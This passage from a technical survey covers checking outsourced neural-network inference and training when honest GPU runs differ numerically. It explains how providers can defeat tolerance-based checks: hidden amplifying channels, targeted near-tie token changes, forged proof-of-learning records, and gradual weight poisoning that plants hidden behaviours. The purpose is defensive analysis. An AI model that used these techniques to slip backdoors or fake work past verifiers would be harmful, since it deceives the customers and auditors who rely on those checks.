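Recall the computation that starts from 0 and adds 100 at each of four steps. Rounding on the provider's machine adds 1 per step, and the tolerance is 3. An honest provider ends at 404. A cheater adds another 2 at every step:

| Step | Cheater's value | Rerun from the cheater's previous value | Difference | Verifier's own run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
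| 1 | 103 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| 2 | 206 | 203 | 3 | 200 | 6 |
| 3 | 309 | 306 | 3 | 300 | 9 |
| 4 | 412 | 409 | 3 | 400 | 12 |

The result is 8 higher than the honest one, yet every step passes. A verifier that runs the whole computation sees a difference of 12 where it would expect about 4. But if it disputes the result, the final check reruns only one step from the agreed input and finds a difference of 3, which is within the tolerance, so the verifier loses its deposit.

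Within a single pass through the model, TOPLOC and the DiFR methods do not have this gap, because their verifier runs the whole model and compares only the end results. A dispute game could also limit the total difference, such as to 6 here. But the referee cannot run the whole model to check this, so the customer would have to trust someone who can.

The shift also depends on how each step changes the deviations from earlier steps. The cheater's four additions of 2 would shift the result by 30 instead of 8 if every step doubled those deviations, and by 3.75 if every step halved them.

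Measurements of honest runs, such as TAO's flat error profile, cannot show which case applies to a cheater. Honest rounding errors point in many directions and partly cancel, but a cheater can choose the direction that the network amplifies most. Suppose a layer multiplies deviations by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along 99 others. A random deviation has on average 1% of its squared length along the amplified direction, so it leaves the layer about as long as it entered. A deviation entirely along that direction becomes ten times as long.

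### A network built to amplify deviations

In some networks, small deviations at each layer can produce a large change in the output. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows this for networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For any such network and any fixed tolerance, there is a second network that computes exactly the same function but lets a provider reach any output within a given range while keeping the deviation at every layer within the tolerance.

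The second network has a few additional channels that contain only zeros in an exact run, so they have no effect. If the provider puts a tiny number into one of them, later layers multiply it and the last layer adds it to the output. In Zamir's example, the tolerance is 0.001, the network has 20 layers and the outputs lie between −20 and 20. Eighteen of the layers each double the deviation, which turns 0.001 into 262. The last layer multiplies this by about 0.15 to give 40, enough to move an output from one end of the range to the other. Only the first layer deviates from a correct calculation, and the weights have ordinary sizes.

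The two networks agree on every input, so benchmark tests would not distinguish them. A commitment to the weights doesn't help either if the extra channels were already in the network when the owner published the commitment. Zamir therefore warns against assuming that whoever built the model did so innocently. The same caution applies to the hidden switches that Szász and colleagues built into an image classifier.

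This construction would probably fail TAO's theoretical check, which allows each number an error proportional to the terms in its sum. In the first layer, the terms for the extra channels are all zero, so the check allows no deviation there. The measured thresholds may be looser, because a percentile profile doesn't record where each error occurred.

The theorem rules out a general proof that keeping every layer within tolerance is enough to preserve the answer, so any proof has to rely on some property of the particular network. It does not show that changes within tolerance can alter the answers of ordinary language models.

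### TAO's attack study

Yao and colleagues tested attacks on three ordinary networks. Their attacker knows the model, the input and all the limits, and can change the output of many operators but not the weights. It calculates how each intermediate number should change to raise the score of a chosen wrong answer relative to that of the model's own answer. It then changes the numbers slightly in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds a limit, and repeats. Each repetition requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

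For each input, they ranked the wrong answers by the gap between their logits and the top answer's, and picked one target at random from each fifth of the ranking. They attacked 2,500 targets per model under the theoretical bounds and 1,250 under the measured thresholds. BERT-large classified texts, ResNet-152 classified images, and Qwen3-8B predicted the next token of a web text. The table covers targets from the fifth with the smallest gaps. The figure in brackets shows how much of the gap failed attacks closed on average.

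| Model | Measured thresholds, tripled | Probabilistic bounds | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% (0.8%) | 0% (8.9%) | 58.6% (94%) |
| ResNet-152 | 0% (12%) | 0% (6.7%) | 0% (34%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% (11%) | 2.4% (40%) | 12.6% (98%) |

More distant targets were usually harder to reach. Under the worst-case bounds, the attack success rate for BERT-large fell from 58.6% for the nearest fifth of targets to 14.6% for the farthest fifth. Under the measured thresholds, no attack succeeded at any distance.

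These results are a good reason not to rely on worst-case bounds alone, and they explain why TAO has a committee that applies tighter limits. They are weaker evidence that the measured thresholds are safe. Yao and colleagues say they loosened the thresholds threefold, but three appears to be the safety factor that TAO already applies. If so, they tested TAO's normal setting with no extra margin. For ResNet-152, the attacker made more progress under that setting than under the probabilistic bounds.

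The attack also used less than the full allowance. It kept its changes below a straight line between the percentiles that TAO checks, although TAO would have accepted larger changes there.

### Near-ties

The targets were also far behind the model's top token. Under the tripled thresholds, the attacks on Qwen3-8B narrowed this gap by an average of 2.05 logits, or 11%. So even in the nearest fifth, a typical target was about 18 logits behind, which made it about 65 million times less likely than the top token. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so the nearest fifth contains about 30,000, nearly all of them absurd continuations.

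A dishonest provider could target the runner-up instead. A shift of 2.05 logits would overturn a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 11%. The study did not test runners-up separately, and they may be harder to promote because the logits of similar words tend to rise and fall together. With the thresholds at their measured values instead of tripled, the average shift was 0.77 logits. Qwen3-8B's first choice leads by less than 0.77 logits at roughly 15% of positions when the temperature is 1, by the earlier formula for sampled tokens. If the attack works equally well on runners-up, the provider could change the token at many of those positions.

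The same figures cast doubt on the claim that permitted deviations do not compound. Honest fp32 runs typically differed by 10⁻⁵ or less at each operator, even near the end of the network. The permitted changes moved the final logits by more than 100,000 times that amount. This is partly because the thresholds allow for the largest honest differences, not the typical ones. Still, the attacks seem to have failed mainly because their targets were so far behind.

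An earlier kind of attack used rounding error to decide near-ties. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied a program that proves an image classifier gives the same answer for every slight variation of an image. They darkened ordinary images until the program could only just certify them, then looked for the variation closest to changing the classification. When they made tiny random changes to that variation, rounding error caused the certified classifier to give a different answer. Each way of running the network rounded differently, so each needed its own images.

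In that attack, the adversary controlled only the input. Deceiving such programs was easier when the adversary could also choose the network's weights. Unlike Jia and Rinard's adversary, a cheating provider can choose the errors. The customer usually chooses the input, but customers may be dishonest too. For example, if a model's answer settles a bet, someone with money on the outcome could search for a question that produces a near-tie and then collude with the provider.

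Many near-ties are harmless because either word would do, but a near-tie between "yes" and "no" can change the answer. A long answer gives the provider many opportunities to change a token, and a single change can alter all the text after it. Token-DiFR averages its scores over many tokens, so it would detect frequent interference but probably not a change to one decisive word. A single token with a gap of 2 logits raises the average over 1,000 tokens by 0.002, while the average for honest runs of Qwen3-8B is 0.05.

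### The same question in bf16

TAO's study fixed the limits and tested whether an attack could succeed within them. AFTUNE's study instead looked for the smallest changes that alter a model's prediction. AFTUNE replays blocks of layers in a secure enclave, and the attacker in the study could change the activations at every boundary between blocks. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and two image models. In one version of the attack, the attacker could cause any different prediction to succeed, and in another it had to cause a specified one.

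In bf16, the harmful changes were often about as small as the error in an honest replay. A tolerance wide enough for honest providers would also accept the attack, and a tighter one would reject too many honest results. In fp32, the honest error was far below even the smallest harmful change in every configuration, so AFTUNE recommends at least fp32 for checking inference. The gap was even larger in fp64, but AFTUNE considers this more than a verifier needs.

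The smallest harmful changes were mostly in the later layers, where a deviation has a shorter path to the output. Larger blocks gave the attacker fewer boundaries to change, so the smallest harmful changes became larger. But larger blocks also increased the honest replay error, so they do not necessarily make harmful changes easier to distinguish from honest error.

AFTUNE adds that such an attack would be difficult in practice even in bf16, because the provider would have to solve an optimization problem for each request while the customer expects an answer almost immediately. The paper calls this a practical obstacle, not a security guarantee. The time pressure offers little protection for jobs that run overnight or for requests that the provider can predict.

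The provider is under even less time pressure in TAO, because it at first commits only to the input and the output. It could return the answer it wants immediately, then search for suitable intermediate values while the challenge window is open. It would risk its deposit if it found none, but it would need these values only if someone challenged the result.

The two studies are consistent, because TAO's success rate of 0% comes from fp32 and does not apply to a service that runs in bf16. Both studies' results favour fp32, but neither study shows that it is safe for every input. AFTUNE's attacker could change activations at no more than a few dozen boundaries, while TAO's models have thousands of operators whose small contributions can add up. The smallest harmful change also depends on the inputs tested. Higher precision makes vulnerable inputs rarer but does not eliminate them, because almost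 any change is enough when two answers are exactly tied.

### Why failed attacks are not a proof

Failed attacks put an upper limit on the success rate only for similar attacks on similar targets. Under the measured thresholds, all 250 attempts in each fifth of the ranking failed, but the true success rate in each fifth could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. A cheater would also choose promising targets instead of random ones.

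A gradient-based search can miss a weakness. In Zamir's network, the extra channels contain exact zeros, and software such as PyTorch treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero. A gradient search that started from the honest run would therefore not detect that these channels affect the output, and the attack would fail. A provider who knew about the channels could still produce any output in the range.

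In TAO's payoff calculation, Yao and colleagues assume that a provider who makes targeted changes escapes any penalty, so the incentives depend on those changes being too expensive to find. They assume that finding them costs much more than the payment for the job and cite the attack results as evidence, but those results measure success rates, not costs. The calculation also omits anything the provider gains from the changed answer itself. A provider who stands to make a large profit from one answer could afford thousands of passes through the model.

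### What a composition theorem would have to show

A composition theorem would derive a limit on the error of the whole computation from the limits on its steps. In its simplest form, let τᵢ be the tolerance at step i and Lᵢ the largest factor by which that step can enlarge a deviation in any direction. Then

final deviation ≤ τ₁·L₂·L₃·…·Lₙ + τ₂·L₃·…·Lₙ + … + τₙ.

In the four-step example, every L is 1 and every τ is 3, so the limit is 12, which equals the difference the cheater achieved. For a network with many layers, the product of the worst-case factors is usually too large for the limit to be useful.

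A useful theorem would need a much tighter limit for the particular network, and perhaps for the particular input. It would have to cover every combination of permitted deviations, not just tiny changes around the honest values. Even then, a limit of ε on the change in every logit would guarantee the answer only when the top logit leads by more than 2ε. For smaller leads, the parties would have to accept more than one answer or treat the result as undecided.

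Lim and Yong note that TAO provides no such theorem for arbitrary tolerances across a transformer. They acknowledge a related gap in their own system, which their company plans to deploy. Its proofs allow a small range of values for some normalization steps, and Lim and Yong have not shown that every allowed value leads to the same tokens. Proving every chunk of the model would not close this gap.

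*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for a simpler computation. The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a claimed sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of inputs without adding them up. In each round, the verifier replaces one variable with a random number, until only one evaluation is left to check. The paper replaces the exact comparison in each round with one that allows a tolerance, and proves that a false claim becomes less likely to pass as its error grows relative to that tolerance.

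In the exact version of the protocol, a false claim survives only if the random number in some round happens to hide the error completely, but in the approximate version a cheater can make a large error look slightly smaller in each round until it falls within the tolerance. The proof limits this progress by showing that a random number is unlikely to shrink the error much, because a low-degree polynomial in one variable cannot be large somewhere and close to zero at most other points. A provider that exploits per-layer tolerances faces no such randomness, since it knows in advance how every later layer will affect its deviation.

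The guarantee requires much higher precision than neural networks normally use. For an inner product of two vectors with about a billion entries, the verifier is guaranteed to reject a claim at least half the time only if the claim's error is at least 2¹¹¹ times the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues suggest calculating with about 111 additional bits, whereas an fp32 number has only 24 significant bits. With 227 additional bits, the chance of accepting such a false claim falls below one in a billion.

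Bitan and colleagues leave computations with many layers, such as neural networks, to future work. In these computations, a cheater can adapt its strategy in ways that the current proof does not cover. Extending the proof would probably require a similar limit for polynomials in several variables, but no useful one exists, because such a polynomial can be close to zero at most points and still be large elsewhere.

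## Tolerance in checking training runs

Deviations that pass at every step can also add up in training, where steps are harder to check than in inference. A verifier checking inference can start from the published model because its weights stay fixed, but training changes the weights at every step. To check step 50,000, a verifier needs the provider's weights from just before it, and often the optimizer's running averages. Training already processes whole texts in parallel, so prefill offers no shortcut, and replaying 100 steps takes about as much computation as running them the first time.

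The update being checked is also small relative to the weights. If a step changes the weights by 0.1% of their norm, the recorded weights will match a replay to within 0.1% even if the provider skipped the step. A tolerance that is small relative to the weights can therefore be too loose to detect a skipped update.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced proof-of-learning, an early attempt to check training with a tolerance. Its uses were settling who trained a disputed model and checking training that a customer had outsourced.

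The provider saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier first tests whether the initial weights look like random draws from the claimed distribution. It then measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and, for each epoch (one pass through the training data), replays the few intervals with the largest moves. Jia and colleagues expected fabricated records to contain unusually large jumps. The verifier accepts an interval if the replayed weights W′ and the recorded weights W satisfy

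‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ has to lie between two measured distances: the largest error in an honest replay, and the distance between two finished models that started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. The normalised error is the first distance divided by the second. A value near 0 leaves plenty of room for a tolerance, while a value near 1 means an honest replay ends about as far from the original as an unrelated model does.

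For ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, Jia and colleagues measured a normalised error of 0.001 when they replayed single steps. The error was 0.955 when they replayed the whole run from the same initial weights with the same batches, because training runs diverge. PyTorch's deterministic settings lowered the whole-run error to 0.569 but reduced the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier therefore has to replay short intervals.

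How short the interval between checkpoints must be depends on the model. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The normalised error was 0.03 for ResNet-20 but 0.33 for the larger ResNet-50 on a harder set of images. A tolerance that accepted honest ResNet-50 runs would also accept weights a third as far away as those of an unrelated model.

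### When the tolerance is larger than the update

The tolerance δ should also be compared with the size of the update, which the two distances that limit δ leave out. Suppose a provider reports that the weights moved by g during an interval, and the replay moves them by g′. Both start from the same recorded weights, so the check reduces to ‖g − g′‖ ≤ δ. If δ is at least the length of g′, the provider can skip the interval's training, report unchanged weights and pass. If δ is at least twice that length, an equally long update in the opposite direction also passes.

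In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that independently trained ResNet-20 models were 71.5 apart on average. They tested a normalised tolerance of 0.008, or a distance of about 0.57. The table applies this tolerance to three honest updates, with sizes invented for illustration.

| Stage of training | Length of honest update | Tolerance | Ratio | Skipped update | Reversed update |
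|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5.7 | 0.57 | 0.1 | fails | fails |
| Late | 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.1 | passes | fails |
| Near the end | 0.2 | 0.57 | 2.9 | passes | passes |

Updates usually shrink as a model converges and its learning rate falls, so a fixed tolerance that is strict early in training can accept almost anything at the end. Jia and colleagues suggested setting the tolerance, δ, to the average length of a few updates. Under that rule, δ is larger than every update shorter than the average.

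### Forged training records

Someone who has stolen a finished model can forge a training history by drawing a straight line from random initial weights to the stolen ones and placing checkpoints along it so close together that each step is far smaller than the tolerance δ. If replaying a step also hardly moves the weights, the replayed and forged checkpoints agree within δ, even though the forger did no training.

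Zhang and colleagues altered the training images so that replaying a training step barely changed the model's weights. They adjusted each batch slightly until the model fitted it almost perfectly and the gradient nearly vanished. In one test, the squared length of the gradient fell from 61 to 0.12, and the changes to the images were invisible. They also moved the initial weights closer to those of the stolen model. They drew values from the required distribution, then put the largest value where the stolen model had its largest weight, and so on down the ranking. The distribution test does not detect this because it ignores the order of the values.

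With ten rounds of adjustment, each forged step took 31 gradient computations, so a forged record of 1,000 steps would take 31,000, about 40% of the 78,000 in the real run. Forged ResNet-20 records somewhat longer than 1,000 steps had smaller replay errors than the honest record on all four distance measures tested, so any tolerance that accepted the honest record would have accepted them too.

Fang and colleagues dispute how much computation this attack takes and how widely it works. When they timed the published code, one part of each adjustment took more than 20 times as long as an ordinary gradient computation. By their count, a 1,000-step forgery would take nearly twice as much computation as honest training, although Zhang and colleagues had measured shorter running times for the forgery. Fang and colleagues also found that the attack on ResNet-50 failed when the verifier shortened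 the intervals and tightened the tolerance tenfold.

Their own attack is much simpler. The forger places the checkpoints along the same line but claims a learning rate close to zero. Replaying an interval then barely changes the weights, whatever the data, so the forger can fill in the rest of the record with random values. This takes at most one forward pass per interval, while honest training takes the equivalent of about three per step. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the forgery takes at most about a thirtieth of the computation of real training. If the line is 71.5 long, each of the 7,800 moves covers about 0.009, less than 2% of the tolerance of 0.57. The attack worked even against a verifier that replayed every interval.

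A second attack exploited the rule for choosing what to replay. If the verifier checks the five largest updates in each epoch, the forger can perform five genuine updates with a high learning rate and invent smaller ones for the rest of the epoch, so the verifier replays only the genuine ones. Choosing the intervals at random after the provider has committed to the record prevents this attack. It does not prevent the attack that uses a near-zero learning rate, because every interval in that record passes.

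### Tolerances that follow the update

Honest replay errors are usually larger early in training than late, so Zhang and colleagues considered a looser tolerance at the start and a tighter one towards the end. This would reduce the slack in the last rows of the table. But they pointed out that a forger could then place the late checkpoints closer together. A tolerance that depends only on the stage of training is still a fixed number for any given interval, so the forger can always stay within it by making a smaller move.

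Fang and colleagues instead tied the tolerance to the two updates being compared:

‖g − g′‖ < α × (the shorter of ‖g‖ and ‖g′‖).

In the forged record, the claimed update might have length 0.009 and the replayed update 0.000001. With α = 1, the tolerance shrinks to 0.000001 and the forgery fails. A skipped update always fails, because its length is zero. The rule also limits the angle between the two updates. For α = 1, the angle must be less than 60 degrees, so the claimed update has to point in roughly the direction training would take.

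With α = 1, the rule rejected both their own near-zero-learning-rate forgeries and those of Zhang and colleagues. In five runs, it never rejected a model honestly trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. That makes sense because a lower learning rate shrinks the update and most of the replay error together. The two would no longer shrink in proportion if updates were so small that the rounding of the stored weights mattered, since rounding error does not shrink with the learning rate.

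An α of 1 is still generous because it allows an error almost as long as the update itself. Fang and colleagues proved that a smallest tolerance exists for any desired rate of accepting honest steps, but they could not say how to find it or whether a cheater could get around it. They concluded that nobody could yet prove this kind of method secure.

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific training runs, also scales a tolerance to the run. It looks for providers who fill a gap in the record by copying snapshots from an earlier epoch. It treats two snapshots exactly one epoch apart as suspiciously close if the distance between them is at most a set multiple of the run's median step. A forger can defeat this test by adding noise about as large as the natural variation between steps, so *SciCheck* also spot-checks committed checkpoints.

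### Poisoned weights in AFTUNE

AFTUNE replays short blocks of training in a secure enclave. It prevents most of these forgeries by fixing the base model, the training data and settings such as the learning rate in advance, so a provider cannot later claim a tiny learning rate or alter the images. The client also chooses the blocks at random instead of looking for large updates.

A tolerance alone would not reliably detect swapped training data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) examined false claims about which examples had produced a given update. Replacing the whole batch left errors several orders of magnitude above those of an honest replay. When only one example was false, the error was sometimes just as conspicuous and sometimes close to the honest level, depending on the model's loss on that example. In a batch of 2,000, each example contributes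 only a two-thousandth of the average gradient, so the effect of replacing one can be hard to distinguish from rounding error, but a hash of the data reveals the swap.

Short blocks are a less complete remedy. They reduce the honest replay error, but they also contain less training, so the update shrinks too and the ratio of error to update need not improve. AFTUNE also divides the error in the weights by the length of the weights, not by the length of the update. If the weights have length 100 and fine-tuning moves them by 0.001 within a block, a relative tolerance of one part in 100,000 is as large as the whole update. The provider still can't save much work this way, because the enclave also checks the activations and gradients, but the provider might alter the weights slightly to plant a hidden behaviour.

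Jin and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest harmful change to the weights. Their attacker could change every weight at once. Depending on the version, the attacker had to make the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared, while behaving normally otherwise, or change its answer to a particular input. They optimised each attack for a single example, since an attack that must work on many examples usually needs larger changes.

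Even these attacks needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the error from an honest replay in bf16. A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B used two published methods that plant hidden behaviours by editing weights. Each edit affected two blocks, whose outputs both differed greatly from the correct ones.

The result is much better than for inference, where harmful changes to bf16 activations were often about as small as honest error. This is probably because an inference replay recomputes activations from scratch, rounding at every operation, whereas in training both sides start the block with identical weights and only the small update to them can differ.

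However, the test covered only a single change made all at once. A provider could instead add a small part of the change in every block and stay within the tolerance each time. The total change possible would depend on the length of the run. Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps, or 16 blocks of eight steps. If later training left each shift unchanged, the provider could accumulate at most 16 times the tolerance, which is too little if a harmful change must be hundreds of times as large. A run of 100,000 steps has 12,500 such blocks, so the same assumption would allow up to 12,500 times the tolerance. Committed inputs and short blocks therefore close the gap that the forgers used but leave long runs open to gradual poisoning, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

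### Comparing gradients

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients instead of weights because, they argue, later operations such as clipping long gradients or multiplying them by a small learning rate can make a deviation look negligible in the weights. Like TAO, their system sets its limits using percentile profiles of the differences between honest runs on different GPUs. A committee replays randomly chosen intervals and decides by majority.

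The provider keeps checkpoints only at the end of each interval. Lengthening the interval from 1 step to 2,000 reduced the stored and transmitted data for a Qwen3 model by a factor of 1,996. Checking added 14.3% to the computation of an unverified run. With fixed training settings, the system rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. When Su and colleagues reused the limits for other datasets, layers and GPUs, the highest rate was 1.1%.

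The system caught every provider that dropped part of a batch, used outdated gradients, lowered the precision or tampered with the data. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them while pushing the gradients in a harmful direction. None of these attacks changed the model's behaviour as intended, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. Proof-of-learning failed to detect some of them even when it checked single steps.

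Su and colleagues calibrate the limits on a short run early in training, when differences between honest runs are largest. This avoids false alarms later, but it leaves a cheater more room as those differences shrink. The method covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, not attacks on the optimizer's stored state, which AFTUNE hashes and checks.

### A limit on the total deviation

A verifier can restrict gradual manipulation by keeping a running total of the differences it has tolerated. Suppose honest steps typically differ by 1, the tolerance for a single step is 3, and the limit on the total over 100 checked steps is 150. An honest provider accumulates about 100, but one that always uses the full tolerance reaches the limit after 50 steps, even though it passes every individual check.

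*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses such totals to check training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence a model. This kind of training shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out. In the paper's system, untrusted GPUs compute the gradients, while a secure enclave on an ordinary processor generates the noise and updates the weights. The enclave also recomputes randomly chosen steps.

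It rejects large differences and records smaller ones in ledgers with fixed limits. Ge and colleagues use these limits to bound, with high probability, the total deviation across the run, including the unchecked steps. Checking added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time of language models, whereas running all the training inside the enclave made it take eight to nine times as long.

Limiting the size of the total deviation does not limit its effect on the model, so Ge and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain by completely replacing a few gradients to steer the model towards one trained without privacy protection. Replacing fewer than 50 gradients, at most about 1% of the steps, improved the model's performance little or not at all. They do not present this as a guarantee against other attacks.

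## Removing the numerical differences instead of tolerating them

Limiting the total deviation still leaves a provider some room to cheat. The alternative is to make honest runs match bit for bit. The tolerance is then zero, and any difference means fraud or a fault. The parties can go back to comparing hashes and using the ordinary dispute game. Some of the cheats described earlier also stop working. For example, a provider that leaves unimportant tokens out of the attention computation can stay within any reasonable tolerance, but it will usually change some of the bits, and the customer loses nothing if it doesn't.

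*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) argues for exact agreement on security grounds. Methods such as TOPLOC assume that numerical differences between honest runs are small enough to ignore, but nobody has shown that ignoring them is safe against a provider who exploits them.

### One order of additions for every GPU

The most direct remedy is to fix the order of every sum. Arun and colleagues wrote a library for Verde called RepOps (reproducible operators) that does this. It can safely compute the entries of a matrix product in parallel because they don't depend on each other, but it adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh.

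Fixed sequences of operations leave parts of the GPU idle, especially when a matrix is small and there are few output numbers to compute in parallel. Large matrix products took about 35% longer than in PyTorch on an Nvidia T4 and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090, but products of matrices 256 wide took about 200% longer. RepOps supports only fp32, because fewer chips follow the IEEE 754 standard in fp16, and it does not yet support models spread over several GPUs.

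ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, applies the same idea to models stored in bf16. Its kernels read the weights in bf16, convert them to fp32 on the chip and add the products with ordinary fp32 instructions instead of tensor cores. The order of additions depends only on the shape of the matrices. An earlier method, LayerCast by Yuan and colleagues, first writes an fp32 copy of each weight matrix to memory. ReproFuse doesn't need this copy, and it ran whole benchmarks 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

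ReproFuse produced identical matrix products on the A100, L40S and H100, but it does not fix the order of additions in attention. In tests with three models and four benchmarks, the text differed between GPUs for one problem, whereas ordinary bf16 runs diverged on 31% to 100% of problems. The gap between the two highest logits matched less often, at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and L40S and only 9.6% when one GPU was an H100. A verifier would therefore accept nearly all of this honest work if it compared the text, but reject most of it if it compared hashes of the logits.

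Higher precision alone makes changed tokens rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of tokens led the runner-up by less than 0.1 logits and smaller leads were proportionally rarer, so reducing the rounding error tenfold makes changed tokens about ten times rarer.

### One configuration for provider and verifier

Exact agreement takes less extra computation if both parties use the same type of GPU and the same software. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which every request specifies the GPU type, driver, software package, sampling rule and random seed. All outputs were identical in 10,000 runs on H100s, but no outputs matched between an A100 and an H100.

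In early tests, faulty memory also caused differences between supposedly identical machines, which the developers dealt with by turning on error correction. Under exact comparison, one flipped bit can make an honest provider appear to have cheated.

EigenAI settles disputes by having a committee rerun the whole request in secure enclaves. The provider keeps its deposit only if at least two thirds of the committee reproduce its output. One honest verifier can therefore detect fraud but cannot prove it alone, and slightly more than a third of the committee could make an honest provider lose its deposit. Exact results restore the one-honest-party guarantee only if the referee can carry out the disputed step itself, as in Verde.

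Even on identical machines, results can vary with the batch size unless the provider uses batch-invariant kernels like those of Thinking Machines. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts their overhead at about 61.5%, and at about 34% for a later version in SGLang, a program for serving language models. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that a single request for a reproducible answer forces the whole batch through the slower kernels. In one test, this cut the server's throughput by 56%.

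Much of this slowdown is avoidable. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the serving software switches between them as the batch changes. Detent tunes the few values that determine which kernel is used for the expected traffic, then keeps them fixed. The built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while Detent took at most 1.17 times as long on average. However, settings tuned for one kind of traffic took up to 4.17 times as long on another. Changing the settings can also change the computed bits, so the provider's commitment should include them.

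Detent may also allow checking by prefill without a tolerance. For each of three models, Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers and later recomputed the token probabilities from the finished text. All the recomputed probabilities matched the originals bit for bit.

Other systems keep the ordinary kernels but control the batch shape. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape only for requests that need protection. Exact agreement is also possible in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model from the company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant, deterministic kernels for training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead".

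### Recording how the provider rounded

For training on different GPU types, Srivastava and colleagues let the machines add in different orders but remove the resulting numerical differences after every layer. Both parties compute in fp64 and round each layer's output to fp32. This usually erases the differences, since they affect only the last digits of the fp64 numbers. But, as with rounding before hashing, the two results can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

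Suppose the lower-precision format can hold only whole numbers. The provider computes 7.4999 and rounds it to 7, while the auditor computes 7.5001 and would round it to 8. The provider records that it rounded down, so the auditor also uses 7.

Copying every rounding decision would introduce new errors. If the provider computes 7.0001, it rounds down to 7, but an auditor who computes 6.9999 and copies "down" would get 6. The provider therefore records a direction only when its value differs from the rounded number by more than a threshold, such as 0.25. For all other values, it tells the auditor to round normally.

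With these logs, training ResNet-50 and fine-tuning GPT-2 gave identical weights on every pair of three GPU types. An auditor of ResNet-50 needed about 25 corrections per training step, but the provider cannot predict which decisions will need correcting, so it logs about 456 million per step. These compress to 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes through the data. Arun and colleagues also object that the differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra fp64 digits.

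The log also gives a cheating provider some freedom. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who knows the auditor's GPU could choose either rounding direction whenever a number lies near a boundary. With n such numbers, it could choose among 2ⁿ models. They expect little harm, because the provider must still use the agreed data and settings, and rounding changed the model less than reordering the data did. But they leave the effect of deliberate choices to future work, and 25 choices per step add up to 25,000 in a thousand steps.

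The auditor's rule, as described, also fails to check whether the auditor's own value is near a boundary. An auditor who computes 7.9 and reads "down" in the log would use 7. A careful auditor should reject such an entry.

### Emulating the provider's chip

An auditor can also imitate the provider's hardware, which lets the provider keep its fast kernels. Like Khattak and Mikaitis, Badash and colleagues worked out how tensor cores order and truncate their additions. Their CPU programs matched the chips' output on all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices.

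Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices this way took 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop-class processor. At that speed, the matrix products for one pass over 1,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about an hour and a half. The method is slow for routine checks but acceptable for a single disputed operator. The programs do not yet cover attention or whole models.

Badash and colleagues state that the auditor needs to know only which GPU the provider used. But kernels can divide a long sum into parts, and Nvidia does not fully disclose how its cuBLAS library does so. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found the divisions by experiment. They filled a sum with zeros except for a tiny number, followed by a large number and its negative. If all three are in the same part, the tiny number disappears when the kernel adds the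 large one. If the large numbers are in a later part, they cancel there and the tiny number remains in the result. They moved the large pair along the sum and found, for example, that cuBLAS divided one sum of 576 products into three parts of 192.

They then wrote kernels that matched cuBLAS on 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix shapes in fp16. In the other 60 cases, cuBLAS was wrong because it left out the end of the sum. For instance, adding 8,648 ones gave 8,640. If the agreed software includes a bug like this, an exact check must reproduce it.

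Yang and colleagues also modified the compiler for Triton, the GPU programming language, to enforce a fixed order of additions. Of 27 kernels they tuned this way, 19 ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the order was unrestricted. A separate program compares compiled kernels without running them and groups those that are certain to give the same bits, so developers can search for a faster kernel without changing the results. It made no false matches among 51,152 configurations, although it sometimes separated kernels that agreed. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether kernels with the same order agree across GPU types.

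### Speed, hardware and software

The methods differ in which hardware they cover and how much they slow the computation.

| Method | Hardware tested | Number formats | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | fp32 | Llama-1B inference takes 58% (A100) to 218% (T4) longer |
| ReproFuse | A100, L40S, H100 | bf16 weights, fp32 arithmetic | typical matrix products take 2.4 times (decoding) to 5.6 times (prefill) as long as in TF32 |
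| EigenAI | H100 | quantized and mixed precision | 1.8% more latency |
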